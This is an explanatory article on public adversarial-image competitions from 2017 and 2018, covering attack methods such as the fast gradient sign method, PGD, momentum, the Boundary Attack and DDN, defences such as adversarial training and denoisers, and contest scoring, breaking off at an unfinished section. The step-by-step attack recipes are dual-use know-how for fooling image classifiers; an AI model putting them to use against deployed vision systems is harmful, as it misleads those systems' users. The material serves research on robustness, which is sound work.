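# Image adversarial competitions after 2017: from the Adversarial Vision Challenge to industry contests

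## Adversarial images, how attacks make them, and the 2017 contest

Image adversarial competitions are public contests to attack and defend image classifiers, programs that label photographs as, for example, "panda" or "school bus". Some teams submit attacks, which alter photographs slightly so that classifiers mislabel them. Others submit defences, which are classifiers built to give the right label despite the changes. Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, organised such a contest in 2017 for NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. Academic groups, the Chinese hacking contest GeekPwn and the retailer Alibaba ran others between 2018 and 2021.

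An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, or in a way that does not mislead people, so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported such examples for deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They also found that an alteration that misleads one network can mislead another trained on different pictures, and most contest attacks rely on this. In the best-known case, reprinted in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a network's label for a photograph switches from "panda" to "gibbon" after a change too small for a person to notice. The problem remains, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still opens with a panda and a nearly identical copy that is mislabelled.

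### Measuring the change, and what the attacker knows

A contest needs a way to measure how much an attack changes an image. Two distances are common, both computed here on pixel values from 0 to 255. L-infinity distance is the largest absolute change to any one pixel value. L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an image has four pixel values and they change by 3, −4, 0 and 0, the L-infinity distance is 4 and the L2 distance is √(9 + 16) = 5.

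On real photographs, one change can be bigger than another by one measure and smaller by the other. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. Raising every value by 1 gives an L-infinity distance of 1 but an L2 distance of about 518. Changing a single value by 100 gives a distance of 100 by both measures. In general, a change of ε to each of N values has L-infinity distance ε and L2 distance ε√N (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017, *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*). The largest change that the rules allow is called the perturbation budget and is also written ε.

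An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives one particular wrong label. The two goals differ widely on ImageNet, the collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that most of this research uses, because many of its classes are similar. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give the example of a German shepherd labelled as a Doberman, which counts as an untargeted success but may not mean much. The attack success rate is the share of images on which an attack reaches its goal. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget.

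Attackers also differ in how much they know about the target model. A white-box attacker has the whole model and can compute its gradients. An attacker with no access to the target can still run a transfer attack, which means computing adversarial examples on their own model, called the surrogate, and hoping they also fool the target. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the share that transfers ranges from a few percent to almost all, depending on the two models and the data. A decision-based attacker falls between these extremes and can send images to the target but gets back only the label.

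### From one gradient step to momentum

A classifier's loss J(x, y) is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label y of an image x. Its gradient with respect to the image lists, for every pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used only the signs in that list. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value by the full budget, up where the sign is positive and down where it is negative:

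$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

For a targeted attack, the attacker puts the target label in place of y and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why one crude step works at all. The model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. Shifting every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect on the output therefore grows with n, while the L-infinity distance stays at ε. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

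Several small steps do better than one large one. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard white-box attack, starts from a random point inside the budget and repeats

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\big)$$

where α is the step size and Clip pulls back any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original. Without the random start this is an older attack, the iterative fast gradient sign method.

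Repeating the step, though, can make transfer attacks less successful. The table gives success rates that Dong and colleagues measured for untargeted attacks computed on one ImageNet network, Inception v3, with a budget of 16. The two iterative attacks used ten steps each.

| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 (transfer) | ResNet-152 (transfer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient sign step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
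| Iterative steps | 100% | 22.8% | 16.2% |
| Iterative steps with momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 35.6% |

The iterative attack is perfect against its own surrogate and worse than a single step against everything else. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting: the steps climb to a peak in the loss that belongs to the surrogate alone. Their remedy, the momentum method, keeps a running sum g of past gradients and follows the sign of that sum:

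$$g_{k+1} = \mu\, g_k + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_k, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_k, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{k+1})$$

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts all steps on one scale. The decay factor μ worked best at 1, where g is the sum of all the scaled gradients so far. Momentum makes successive steps point in more similar directions, which may carry the image past peaks specific to one model. The paper also offers a simpler explanation, that steadier steps produce a larger L2 change, which alone may help transfer.

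The second ingredient is to attack several surrogates at once by averaging their logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities. Adversarial images made this way on three networks misled a fourth, Inception v3, 87.9% of the time with momentum and 72.1% without it. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) still lists the momentum method among the typical attacks.

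### Adversarial training

The obvious defence is to train the network on adversarial examples generated as training proceeds. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the network's error on one-step adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained with random noise of the same size instead still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial images.

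In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Aleksander Madry and colleagues set up the same idea as a min-max problem over the model's parameters θ:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation δ within the budget that increases the loss most, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. The worst perturbation changes whenever the parameters do, but Danskin's theorem shows that, for continuously differentiable functions, the gradient computed at that perturbation still gives a valid direction for lowering the whole expression.

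Adversarial training requires extra computation because every training step includes an attack. In 2017, ImageNet was too large for training with multi-step attacks. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) noted that adversarial training at that scale used one-step attacks instead. The best public ImageNet models of this kind came from ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples computed on other, fixed networks. These models were the baseline that contestants had to beat.

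### The 2017 contest

Teams submitted programs, and Google Brain ran them on 5,000 secret ImageNet-style images. For each batch of 100 images, the organisers drew an L-infinity limit at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16, and clipped any perturbation that exceeded it. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. All attacks ran before the defences classified the results, so no attack program could query a defence, and attacks had to work by transfer. Teams did get scores from three practice rounds, however. An attack's score was its success rate averaged over all defences, and a defence's score was its accuracy averaged over all attacks.

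TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. The table compares its scores with the organisers' best baselines. It also includes the score against the single worst opponent, which Kurakin and colleagues computed only afterwards.

| Track | TSAIL's entry | Average score | Best baseline | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attack | Momentum ensemble | 78.2% | 34.6% | 13.6% |
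| Targeted attack | Momentum ensemble | 40.2% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Defence | Guided denoiser | 95.3% | 77.3% | 11.8% |

The untargeted entry used the momentum method with ten steps on eight surrogates, four of them adversarially trained. The targeted win is less impressive than it looks because the team saw no transfer of targeted examples between models, so it used its computing time on a few public networks that defenders were likely to have built on. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) describe this in *CAAD 2018* as relying on white-box success against guessed models.

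TSAIL's defence was a denoiser, a second network that removes the perturbation before the classifier gets the image. Liao and colleagues first trained one to restore the original pixels. It did this fairly well, but on images attacked with a budget of 4, computed on known models, accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 20.0%. The little noise that remained grew from layer to layer inside the classifier. They therefore trained the denoiser to match the classifier's internal responses to the clean image, minimising ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖₁, where x̂ is the denoised image and f the output of one of the last layers. When f was the logits, accuracy on the same attacked images reached 75.2%, even though the denoised images contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones. Accuracy on clean images fell by half a point. The contest entry averaged four classifiers, each with its own denoiser.

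Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) took second place, at 92.4%, with a simpler method, described in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*. Their program resized each image to a random size, padded it at random with zeros to 331 by 331 pixels, and passed it to the baseline model from ensemble adversarial training, averaging the results over 30 such draws. That model scored 77.3% on its own and ranked 56th. The team reasoned that iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of the network they are computed on, so resizing and padding the image may destroy the structure of the perturbation.

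These averages overstate the defences' robustness because they include many weak attacks, as well as targeted attacks, which seldom transferred. In the worst case, an attack without access to the model left the winning denoiser with 11.8% accuracy and the random resizing entry with 25.2%. The defence in 24th place had the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%.

### White-box tests of the winning defences

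By April 2018 other researchers had broken both ideas with white-box attacks. Part of the explanation is gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without eliminating the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues list three design features that can cause it: operations with no usable derivative, randomness, and computations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They also warn that something is wrong with the gradients if a transfer attack beats a white-box attack, or if random guessing inside the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient steps miss. Of nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference, seven relied on gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly.

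Random resizing is a case of the second kind. A gradient computed for one random draw is of little use against the next. Xie and colleagues counted 12,528 possible combinations of size and padding and called an attack on all of them "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues didn't need to attack them all. They averaged the gradient over a sample of draws at every step, and accuracy fell from 32.8%, the figure under the defenders' own strongest attack, to 0% with a budget of 8/255. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) reduced accuracy from 36% to about 1% with a budget of only 2/255.

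Neither test used the exact contest entry. Athalye's group attacked the resizing layers on an ordinary Inception v3, and Uesato's group tested each defensive idea without adversarial training. Still, it seems unlikely that the full entry would have withstood such attacks. Xie and colleagues reported that, without the resizing, two white-box attacks that search for the smallest L2 change needed to cause an error cut the underlying adversarially trained model's accuracy to below 1%.

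The denoiser was easier to break, and its failure did not involve gradient masking. The denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network, so an attacker can treat it and the classifier as one model and run PGD through both. Athalye and Carlini (2018) did this in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. With a budget of 4/255, they reduced accuracy to 0%, and their targeted attacks succeeded every time. Uesato and colleagues reduced accuracy from 75% to 0% with a budget of 2. The original paper had reported good "white-box" results, but against attacks that targeted classifiers without the denoiser in front. A footnote in that paper acknowledges that such an attacker is "oblivious".

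PGD adversarial training held up in the same tests. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes, it kept 47% robust accuracy with a budget of 8. Uesato and colleagues also tried an attack that needs no gradients, to check for hidden gradient masking. For just 0.2% of images, that attack succeeded where PGD had failed.

One can object that these results don't diminish the winners' achievement, because nobody in the contest had white-box access. Liao and colleagues considered white-box attacks less likely in practice, and Kurakin and colleagues concluded that reasonable robustness might be possible when the attacker lacks the model. Athalye and Carlini answer that keeping a model's parameters secret doesn't keep the existence of a defence secret, and that in their experience defences that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against other attacks too. The contest's own worst-case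 scores support their view.

Under its rules, the 2017 contest did not measure how much an attacker gains by querying the target, which the Adversarial Vision Challenge allowed in 2018. It also did not measure whether a winning defence was robust or whether nobody had yet run the attack that would break it.

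## The Adversarial Vision Challenge of 2018: rules, scoring and results

The Adversarial Vision Challenge ran from July to November 2018 as an official NeurIPS competition. Its organisers came from the University of Tübingen, Google Brain, Pennsylvania State University and EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. As in 2017, some teams submitted attacks and others defences, but an attack could now send images to the target model and get back the predicted label.

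### Why attacks saw only labels

In their proposal, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) describe the design as a compromise between two earlier projects. The first was the 2017 contest, which used transfer attacks. The organisers thought these were much easier to resist than attacks made for a particular model. The second was the Robust Vision Benchmark, an ongoing test that the Tübingen group had started in August 2017. It gave attacks access to a model's gradients and its confidence scores, the probabilities it assigns to its labels. This access is useful for studying a model, but deployed systems such as autonomous cars reveal neither.

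A defence can also easily distort its gradients and confidence scores, so a contest built on gradient attacks might have rewarded gradient masking. It can't hide its label in the same way, because it has to output the correct one. The organisers therefore considered decision-based attacks much harder to defend against, even though they use less information.

The proposal is less convincing about transfer attacks. It cites the 2017 contest as evidence that ensemble adversarial training defends effectively against them, but that contest's worst-case scores suggest otherwise, and the winners of both attack tracks in 2018 relied mainly on transfer.

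### The rules and the defences they excluded

The contest used Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. In a later chapter, also called *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020) explain that full ImageNet would have required too much computing from entrants and that people often struggle to recognise the even smaller images in CIFAR-10. The organisers collected new photographs for testing, released 500 for development and kept the rest secret until the end.

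The challenge had three tracks: defences, untargeted attacks and targeted attacks. None had a perturbation budget. Attacks had to succeed with the smallest possible change to the image, measured in L2 distance, while defences had to make that change as large as possible.

An attack could send at most 1,000 queries per image, a tight limit compared with the hundreds of thousands that the Boundary Attack typically needs, according to *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018). The Boundary Attack is a decision-based method that starts from a mislabelled image and moves it step by step towards the original. Each model had 40 milliseconds to label an image on an Nvidia K80 graphics processor (GPU), and each attack had 900 seconds for a batch of ten images. If a model took its full 40 milliseconds per query, using every query allowed for the batch would take 400 of those seconds.

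Models also had to be deterministic, always giving the same image the same label. This excluded random resizing, the method that took second place in 2017. The rule makes sense for a contest about distances, because there is no fixed distance to the nearest mislabelled image if a model's label for an image varies between queries. But randomness might have protected models in this contest, since an attacker may have to send a random model the same image several times to learn its usual label, and each attacker had only 1,000 queries. Athalye and colleagues broke random resizing by averaging gradients, which no attacker in this contest could compute on the target model. The contest therefore left open how much randomness helps against an attacker with few queries.

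Another rule required models to be stateless, so that earlier queries had no effect on later answers. Otherwise a model could have stored the clean photograph at the start of an attack and then given its label to every similar image that followed. The organisers planned to test whether a model's answers depended on earlier queries. However, the rule also excluded a defence that a real online service might well use, which is to detect and block an account that sends hundreds of nearly identical images.

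Models had to return a label for every legitimate image. If a model returned an error or no label, the organisers counted the image as adversarial, so defences that detect and reject suspicious images were no use. The rules permitted denoisers, which had won in 2017. But Brunner and colleagues heard from other teams that most of the winning models used variants of ensemble adversarial training and that denoisers were "notably absent".

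### How the organisers scored models and attacks

Let S be the set of test images, and let ŝ(a, m) be the mislabelled version of image s that attack a finds for model m. Let A₅ be the five best attacks and M₅ the five best models. The two scores are

$$\mathrm{ModelScore}(m) = \underset{s \in S}{\mathrm{median}} \; \min_{a \in A_5} \| s - \hat{s}(a, m) \|_2$$

$$\mathrm{AttackScore}(a) = \underset{s \in S,\; m \in M_5}{\mathrm{median}} \; \| s - \hat{s}(a, m) \|_2$$

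Higher scores are better for models and lower scores are better for attacks. If an attack found no adversarial image, the organisers used the distance from the photograph to a uniform grey image instead.

This invented example has three images, two attacks (X and Y) and two models (P and Q). The numbers are L2 distances, and attack Y fails once.

| Image | P under X | P under Y | Smallest for P | Q under X | Q under Y | Smallest for Q |
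|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 20 (grey image) | 7 |

Model P's score is the median of 2, 3 and 8, which is 3. Model Q's is the median of 1, 2 and 7, which is 2, so P wins. An attack's score is the median of its distances against both models combined. Attack X's six distances are 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9, with a median of 5. Attack Y's are 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 20, with a median of 4.5, so Y wins despite its failure.

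Taking the smallest distance for each image avoids the averaging that made models look more robust than they were in 2017. In the example, P's score of 3 is lower than its median distance under either attack alone (6 for X and 5 for Y), because different attacks do best on different images.

The organisers chose the median so that a few extreme values would not decide the result. However, a model could be very fragile on almost half of all photographs and still score well. P's score, for example, would still be 3 if the distance for image 1 fell to 0. The formula also assigns a distance of zero to any photograph that the model mislabels without an attack.

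The five best scores on the leaderboard of AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* are 1.600, 1.639, 2.124, 2.224 and 2.293. The organisers divided pixel values by 255 before computing distances, according to *NIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge*, a copy of the contest's software guide on the code index Ecosyste.ms. A distance of 1.6, spread evenly over the 12,288 values of a Tiny ImageNet picture, therefore changes each value by about 3.7 on the 0 to 255 scale.

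Brunner and colleagues report results for several attacks, all measured against the top five models. In the untargeted track, adding random noise and keeping the smallest change that worked gave a median change of 11.15. Replacing the noise with smoother random patterns lowered the median to 4.28, enough for a place in the top ten. The high rank of such a crude method suggests that the field behind the leaders was weak. The targeted track was much harder. The standard Boundary Attack reached only 20.2 there, and the team's own entry, which took second place, reached 9.5.

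### Finding the top five and paying for it

Each model's score depends on the top five attacks and each attack's score on the top five models, so neither ranking can be determined without the other. The organisers accepted this circularity because it concentrated the testing on the strongest opponents and because testing every model against every attack would have taken too much computation.

During the contest they broke the circle by fixing the top five for a while. Each new submission ran against the current five opponents on 200 validation images, and a participant could submit up to five times a day in each track. Twice, the organisers froze submissions for 72 hours and chose a new top five by elimination:

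1. They ran every attack against every model on 10 images and kept the better half of each side.
2. They ran the survivors on 20 images and halved the field again, and continued in this way until ten models and ten attacks remained.
3. They ran those ten against each other on 200 secret images and took the best five of each.

The final evaluation followed the same steps but ended with 500 secret images from no earlier round.

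Brendel and colleagues calculate how much computing time elimination saves with 100 attacks and 100 models. With 200 images and 1,000 queries per image, a full comparison takes 100 × 100 × 200 × 1,000 = 2 billion queries. At 40 milliseconds each, that is 80 million seconds, or about 925 days on one GPU. Elimination reduces this to at most 82 GPU-days. By the same arithmetic, the first round takes about 46 GPU-days, even with only 10 images, and the last round, with ten attacks and ten models, takes about 9. Amazon donated $65,000 worth of cloud computing for the evaluations.

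The organisers say the circularity did not affect the final ranking because the final evaluation began by testing all models against all attacks, and this is mostly right. A median over 10 images is a rough estimate, so a good entry could have been eliminated early by bad luck. But it would have taken very bad luck to finish in the lower half, so the procedure probably put few leading entries at risk.

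### Entrants and winners

The defence track had 352 participants, the untargeted attack track 96 and the targeted attack track 63. Together they made well over 3,000 submissions. The organisers' proposal lists 187 people in the 2017 defence track and 153 and 107 in that year's two attack tracks. If the two counts are comparable, participation almost doubled in defence and fell by more than a third in attacks.

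| Place | Defence | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Petuum-CMU | JeromeR | Petuum-CMU |
| 2 | Wilson | csy530216 | ttbrunner |
| 3 | JeromeR | Petuum-CMU | JeromeR |

Petuum-CMU was linked to the AI company Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University. JeromeR consisted of Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann of ÉTS, an engineering school in Montreal. Wilson and csy530216 came from Tsinghua University. Yinpeng Dong, a member of csy530216, was the lead author of the momentum method that won in 2017. The team ttbrunner worked at fortiss, a research institute in Munich.

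Two teams placed in all three tracks, probably because their defences helped them build attacks. Both reported that robust models make better surrogates for transfer attacks. All three winning defences used some form of adversarial training.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) describes the method behind Petuum-CMU's entry in the defence track and reports that it beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean L2 distance. The official score, however, is a median.

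### The winning defences under three sets of attacks

After the contest, Brendel and colleagues retested the three winning defences alongside two baseline models. One was an ordinary ResNet-18. The other was a ResNet-50 with adversarial logit pairing, a form of adversarial training that also pushes a network to give similar logits to a clean image and its attacked version. Brendel and colleagues describe the results without giving numbers.

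| Attacks | What the attacks could use | Result for the winning defences |
|---|---|---|
| Five baseline attacks from the first round | Labels, 1,000 queries | Substantial gain over the baseline models |
| Five winning untargeted attacks | Labels, 1,000 queries | Substantial gain over the baseline models |
| Four gradient-based attacks | The whole model | Gain carries over "to a small extent" |

The defences thus improved a great deal under the contest's own conditions but only a little against an attacker with full access. The organisers present the small carry-over as a welcome surprise, since the contest never tested white-box robustness. However, an attack limited to 1,000 queries usually finds a mislabelled image that is not the closest one, so a defence can raise its score either by moving the mislabelled images further away or by making the close ones harder to find without gradients.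 White-box attacks usually get nearer to the true smallest distance, so a gain that mostly disappears under them may come largely from making close images harder to find. The white-box figures could also overstate the defences' robustness, because the organisers used general gradient-based attacks and did not report designing new ones for each defence.

The winning attacks also improved on the baseline attacks, coming much closer to the white-box results with the same 1,000 queries. In the organisers' sample pictures, the smallest untargeted changes that defeated the winning defences were hard to see on a parking meter. They were clearly visible on a lighthouse and a bus but would not mislead a person. Targeted changes were much larger, and some contained recognisable pieces of the target class, such as dog faces or parts of a pizza.

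Brendel and colleagues call this a successful "co-evolution" of attacks and defences. The comparison supports a weaker claim, that both were better at the end than at the beginning. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from competing against one another and how much came from teams bringing better methods. Teams also had fewer chances to adapt than intended, because the organisers had planned to renew the top five every two weeks but did so only twice.

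There is firmer support for their practical warning that a deployed system is not safe from adversarial examples just because it hides its internals or limits the number of queries. The improved attacks confirm this for systems that answer every query without considering earlier ones, as every model in the contest had to do.

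## Attacks that see only the predicted label: the winning methods of 2018

Although the organisers designed the Adversarial Vision Challenge for decision-based attacks, the winners of both attack tracks relied on transfer. They used the target's labels mainly to choose the best of their adversarial examples or to shrink its perturbation. The runners-up searched with labels but also used surrogate models. Teams used surrogates largely because an attack can learn so little from 1,000 labels, as the organisers' baseline attack shows.

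### The Boundary Attack

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack seven months before the contest opened. The attack starts with an image that the model labels differently from the original photograph, then moves that image towards the photograph. Most other attacks start with the photograph and change it until the label flips. The Boundary Attack's starting image is random noise for an untargeted attack and a picture of the target class for a targeted one.

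If d is the current L2 distance to the photograph, each step works like this:

1. Draw random noise and scale its length to a small fraction of d.
2. Add the noise, then pull the result back to distance d, so that the image has moved sideways and is no further from the photograph.
3. Move the image a small fraction of the way towards the photograph.
4. Send it to the model, keep it if the label is still wrong, and otherwise go back to the previous image.

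The image thus travels along the decision boundary, the surface between correctly labelled and mislabelled images. The attack also adjusts its step sizes. If about half of the sideways moves stay on the mislabelled side, the boundary is roughly flat at that scale and the moves are the right size. If far fewer do, the attack shortens the moves.

With enough queries, the Boundary Attack does about as well as white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, its median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini-Wagner attack. DeepFool is a white-box attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary. Carlini-Wagner was then the standard white-box method for small L2 changes. Gradient masking doesn't stop the Boundary Attack, because the attack never uses a gradient.

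The Boundary Attack needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image to converge on ResNet-50, while DeepFool needed 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations. Brendel and colleagues point out that finding a change too small to notice takes far fewer queries than full convergence, but their example of a targeted attack still took about 10,000 queries to produce a convincing picture.

### Why 1,000 queries are few

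A Tiny ImageNet picture has 12,288 pixel values, so an attack has to choose a direction in 12,288 dimensions. A random direction in that space is almost at right angles to any given direction, including the one back to the photograph. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√12,288, or 0.009.

Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, worked out what this means for an attack that only adds random noise. Suppose that the noise has standard deviation σ in each of n pixel values and that nothing pulls the image towards the photograph. The probability that a step brings the image closer and keeps it mislabelled is then at most

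$$\frac{4d^2}{\sigma^2 n^2}$$

When σ is 1% of d, the value they use, this comes to about 1 in 3,800 for a Tiny ImageNet picture. An attack with 1,000 queries would probably make no progress.

The third step of the Boundary Attack avoids this problem by moving the image towards the photograph every time. But the attack still has to find sideways moves that lead to closer parts of the boundary, and each query gives only a yes-or-no answer. A thousand queries give about one answer for every 12 pixel values.

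The starting point matters too. According to Brunner and colleagues, the original code moves the image 1% of the way to the photograph at each step. If one query in five succeeds, 1,000 queries reduce the distance by a factor of about 7.5, so an attack that starts far from the photograph is still far from it at the end. The leading teams started closer, chose better directions, or both.

### JeromeR: surrogate directions and a boundary search

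JeromeR won the untargeted track. The team trained 11 surrogates, five in the ordinary way and six adversarially, and took two directions from each. One was the gradient of the surrogate's loss. The other was the direction of a very small change that misleads the surrogate, found with a new white-box attack of the team's own, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN). As the team explains in the contest chapter by Brendel and colleagues, the attack then went through these steps:

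1. Move away from the photograph in one of the 22 directions, increasing the distance exponentially until the target's label is wrong.
2. Locate the boundary by binary search, which halves the remaining interval with each query.
3. Do the same for the other directions and keep the closest mislabelled image.
4. Refine that image with the Boundary Attack.

If each search took 20 queries, for example, the 22 directions would use 440 and leave 560 for the refinement. Each search needs few queries because it looks for a single number, the distance to the boundary along a known line. Rony and Hafemann's guide to their code, *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), gives the same outline and includes a sample attack that needs only one adversarially trained surrogate.

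The method was less reliable in the targeted track, where the team often found no adversarial image and submitted a training image of the target class instead. This is probably because a straight line can easily miss the region of one particular class, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds almost anywhere beyond the boundary. JeromeR still came third, perhaps partly because the scoring used medians.

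DDN solves a problem with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimises the size of the change to the image plus a constant C times a penalty for failing to mislead the model. If C is too small, the attack fails, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best C for handwritten digits ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ depending on the image, so the attack has to search for it for each image.

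DDN has no such constant. It keeps a change δ, which supplies the direction, and a separate length ε. In an untargeted attack, with g as the gradient of the loss at the current image, each step computes

$$\delta_k = \delta_{k-1} + \alpha \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \epsilon_k = \begin{cases} 0.95\,\epsilon_{k-1} & \text{if the current image is mislabelled} \\ 1.05\,\epsilon_{k-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

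$$x_k = x + \epsilon_k \frac{\delta_k}{\|\delta_k\|_2}$$

The length shrinks by 5% after each success and grows by 5% after each failure, while the gradient keeps improving the direction. Once the direction settles, the image crosses back and forth over the boundary. One success and one failure together multiply the length by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the crossings gradually get closer to the smallest change.

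On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, DDN with 100 steps took under 10 minutes and found a median L2 change of 0.32, with pixel values divided by 255. The Carlini-Wagner attack took more than 35 hours and found 0.40. DeepFool found a smaller median change than either, 0.27, but it failed on 1.5% of the images, and Rony and colleagues found it weaker against adversarially trained models. Speed mattered because the contest allowed 90 seconds per image in total, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needed about 128 seconds per ImageNet photograph, although the contest's images were much smaller. DDN's speed also made it practical for adversarial training, which JeromeR used for four of the surrogates and for its defence.

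### Petuum-CMU: transfer from robust models

Petuum-CMU won the targeted track and came third in the untargeted one with a simpler attack. According to the team's outline in the contest chapter, the attack makes three adversarial images on the surrogate, using PGD, the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool. It then tries them on the target model and keeps the successful image closest to the original.

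As outlined, the attack needs three labels from the target for each image, out of the 1,000 allowed. The actual program may have used more, since Brunner and colleagues write that such transfer attacks typically run the target on intermediate images and take only the gradient from the surrogate. But Petuum-CMU described no search using the target's labels, so the quality of the surrogates must explain most of its success.

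The targeted entry averaged the logits of two surrogates, a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-152, and the untargeted entry used a single ResNet-34. The team trained all the surrogates with the method behind its winning defence, which balances accuracy on clean images against accuracy on adversarial ones. It reported that attacks transferred well only when the surrogates had both kinds of accuracy. Brunner and colleagues say that most of the winning attacks used large ensembles, but the first-placed targeted attack evidently did not need one.

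Third, the team observed that models differ in how vulnerable they are on different classes of image, so several attack methods together do better than any one alone. Since the contest measured each image separately, an entrant could try all three methods and submit only the best result.

### csy530216: an evolutionary search

The runner-up in the untargeted track, csy530216, used its queries for a random search over 300 values instead of the full picture's 12,288. Its attack draws noise as a 10 by 10 colour image, enlarges it to 40 by 40 pixels by interpolation, and surrounds it with zeros to fill the 64 by 64 picture. The noise is therefore smooth and falls on the middle of the picture, where the main object usually is.

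Each candidate image is closer to the photograph by a fraction μ of the current distance. The attack moves the current image towards the photograph by that fraction, adds the noise, and rescales the result so that the noise does not increase the distance again. If the target still mislabels the candidate, it becomes the current image. The team adjusted μ with an old rule from evolution strategies, a family of methods that optimise by random mutation and selection:

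$$\mu \leftarrow \mu \cdot e^{P - 1/5}$$

P is the recent success rate. The steps get longer when more than a fifth of the candidates succeed and shorter when fewer do.

The attack also learns which of the 300 values are worth changing. It keeps a separate variance for each, which is the diagonal of a covariance matrix, and draws larger noise where the variance is higher. After every success it updates a running average p of the successful noise z and then each variance c:

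$$p \leftarrow 0.99\,p + \sqrt{0.01 \times 1.99}\;\frac{z}{\sigma}, \qquad c_i \leftarrow 0.999\,c_i + 0.001\,p_i^2$$

This second part cannot have contributed much in the contest. If a fifth of 1,000 queries succeed, the attack makes 200 updates, and the starting value still has a weight of 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%, at the end. Even with 10,000 queries, in the later paper's tests on face recognition, adapting the variances reduced the mean squared change by less than a tenth. Using the variances to select a twentieth of the values for each step reduced it by roughly another 30%, but the contest entry did not do this.

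The full method is much better than the Boundary Attack when few queries are available. Dong and colleagues measured the mean squared change needed to stop the face recognition model SphereFace from matching two photographs of the same person. The table converts their results into a typical change per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Queries | Boundary Attack | Evolutionary attack |
|---|---|---|
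| 1,000 | 38.7 | 10.2 |
| 5,000 | 24.6 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 6.7 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The two attacks are almost equal after 100,000 queries, so the evolutionary attack mainly reaches a similar result sooner. A change of 10 per pixel value after 1,000 queries is still large, and that attack started from random noise. In the contest, csy530216 instead started from an image that transferred from the organisers' adversarially trained ResNet-50.

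### ttbrunner: biased sampling

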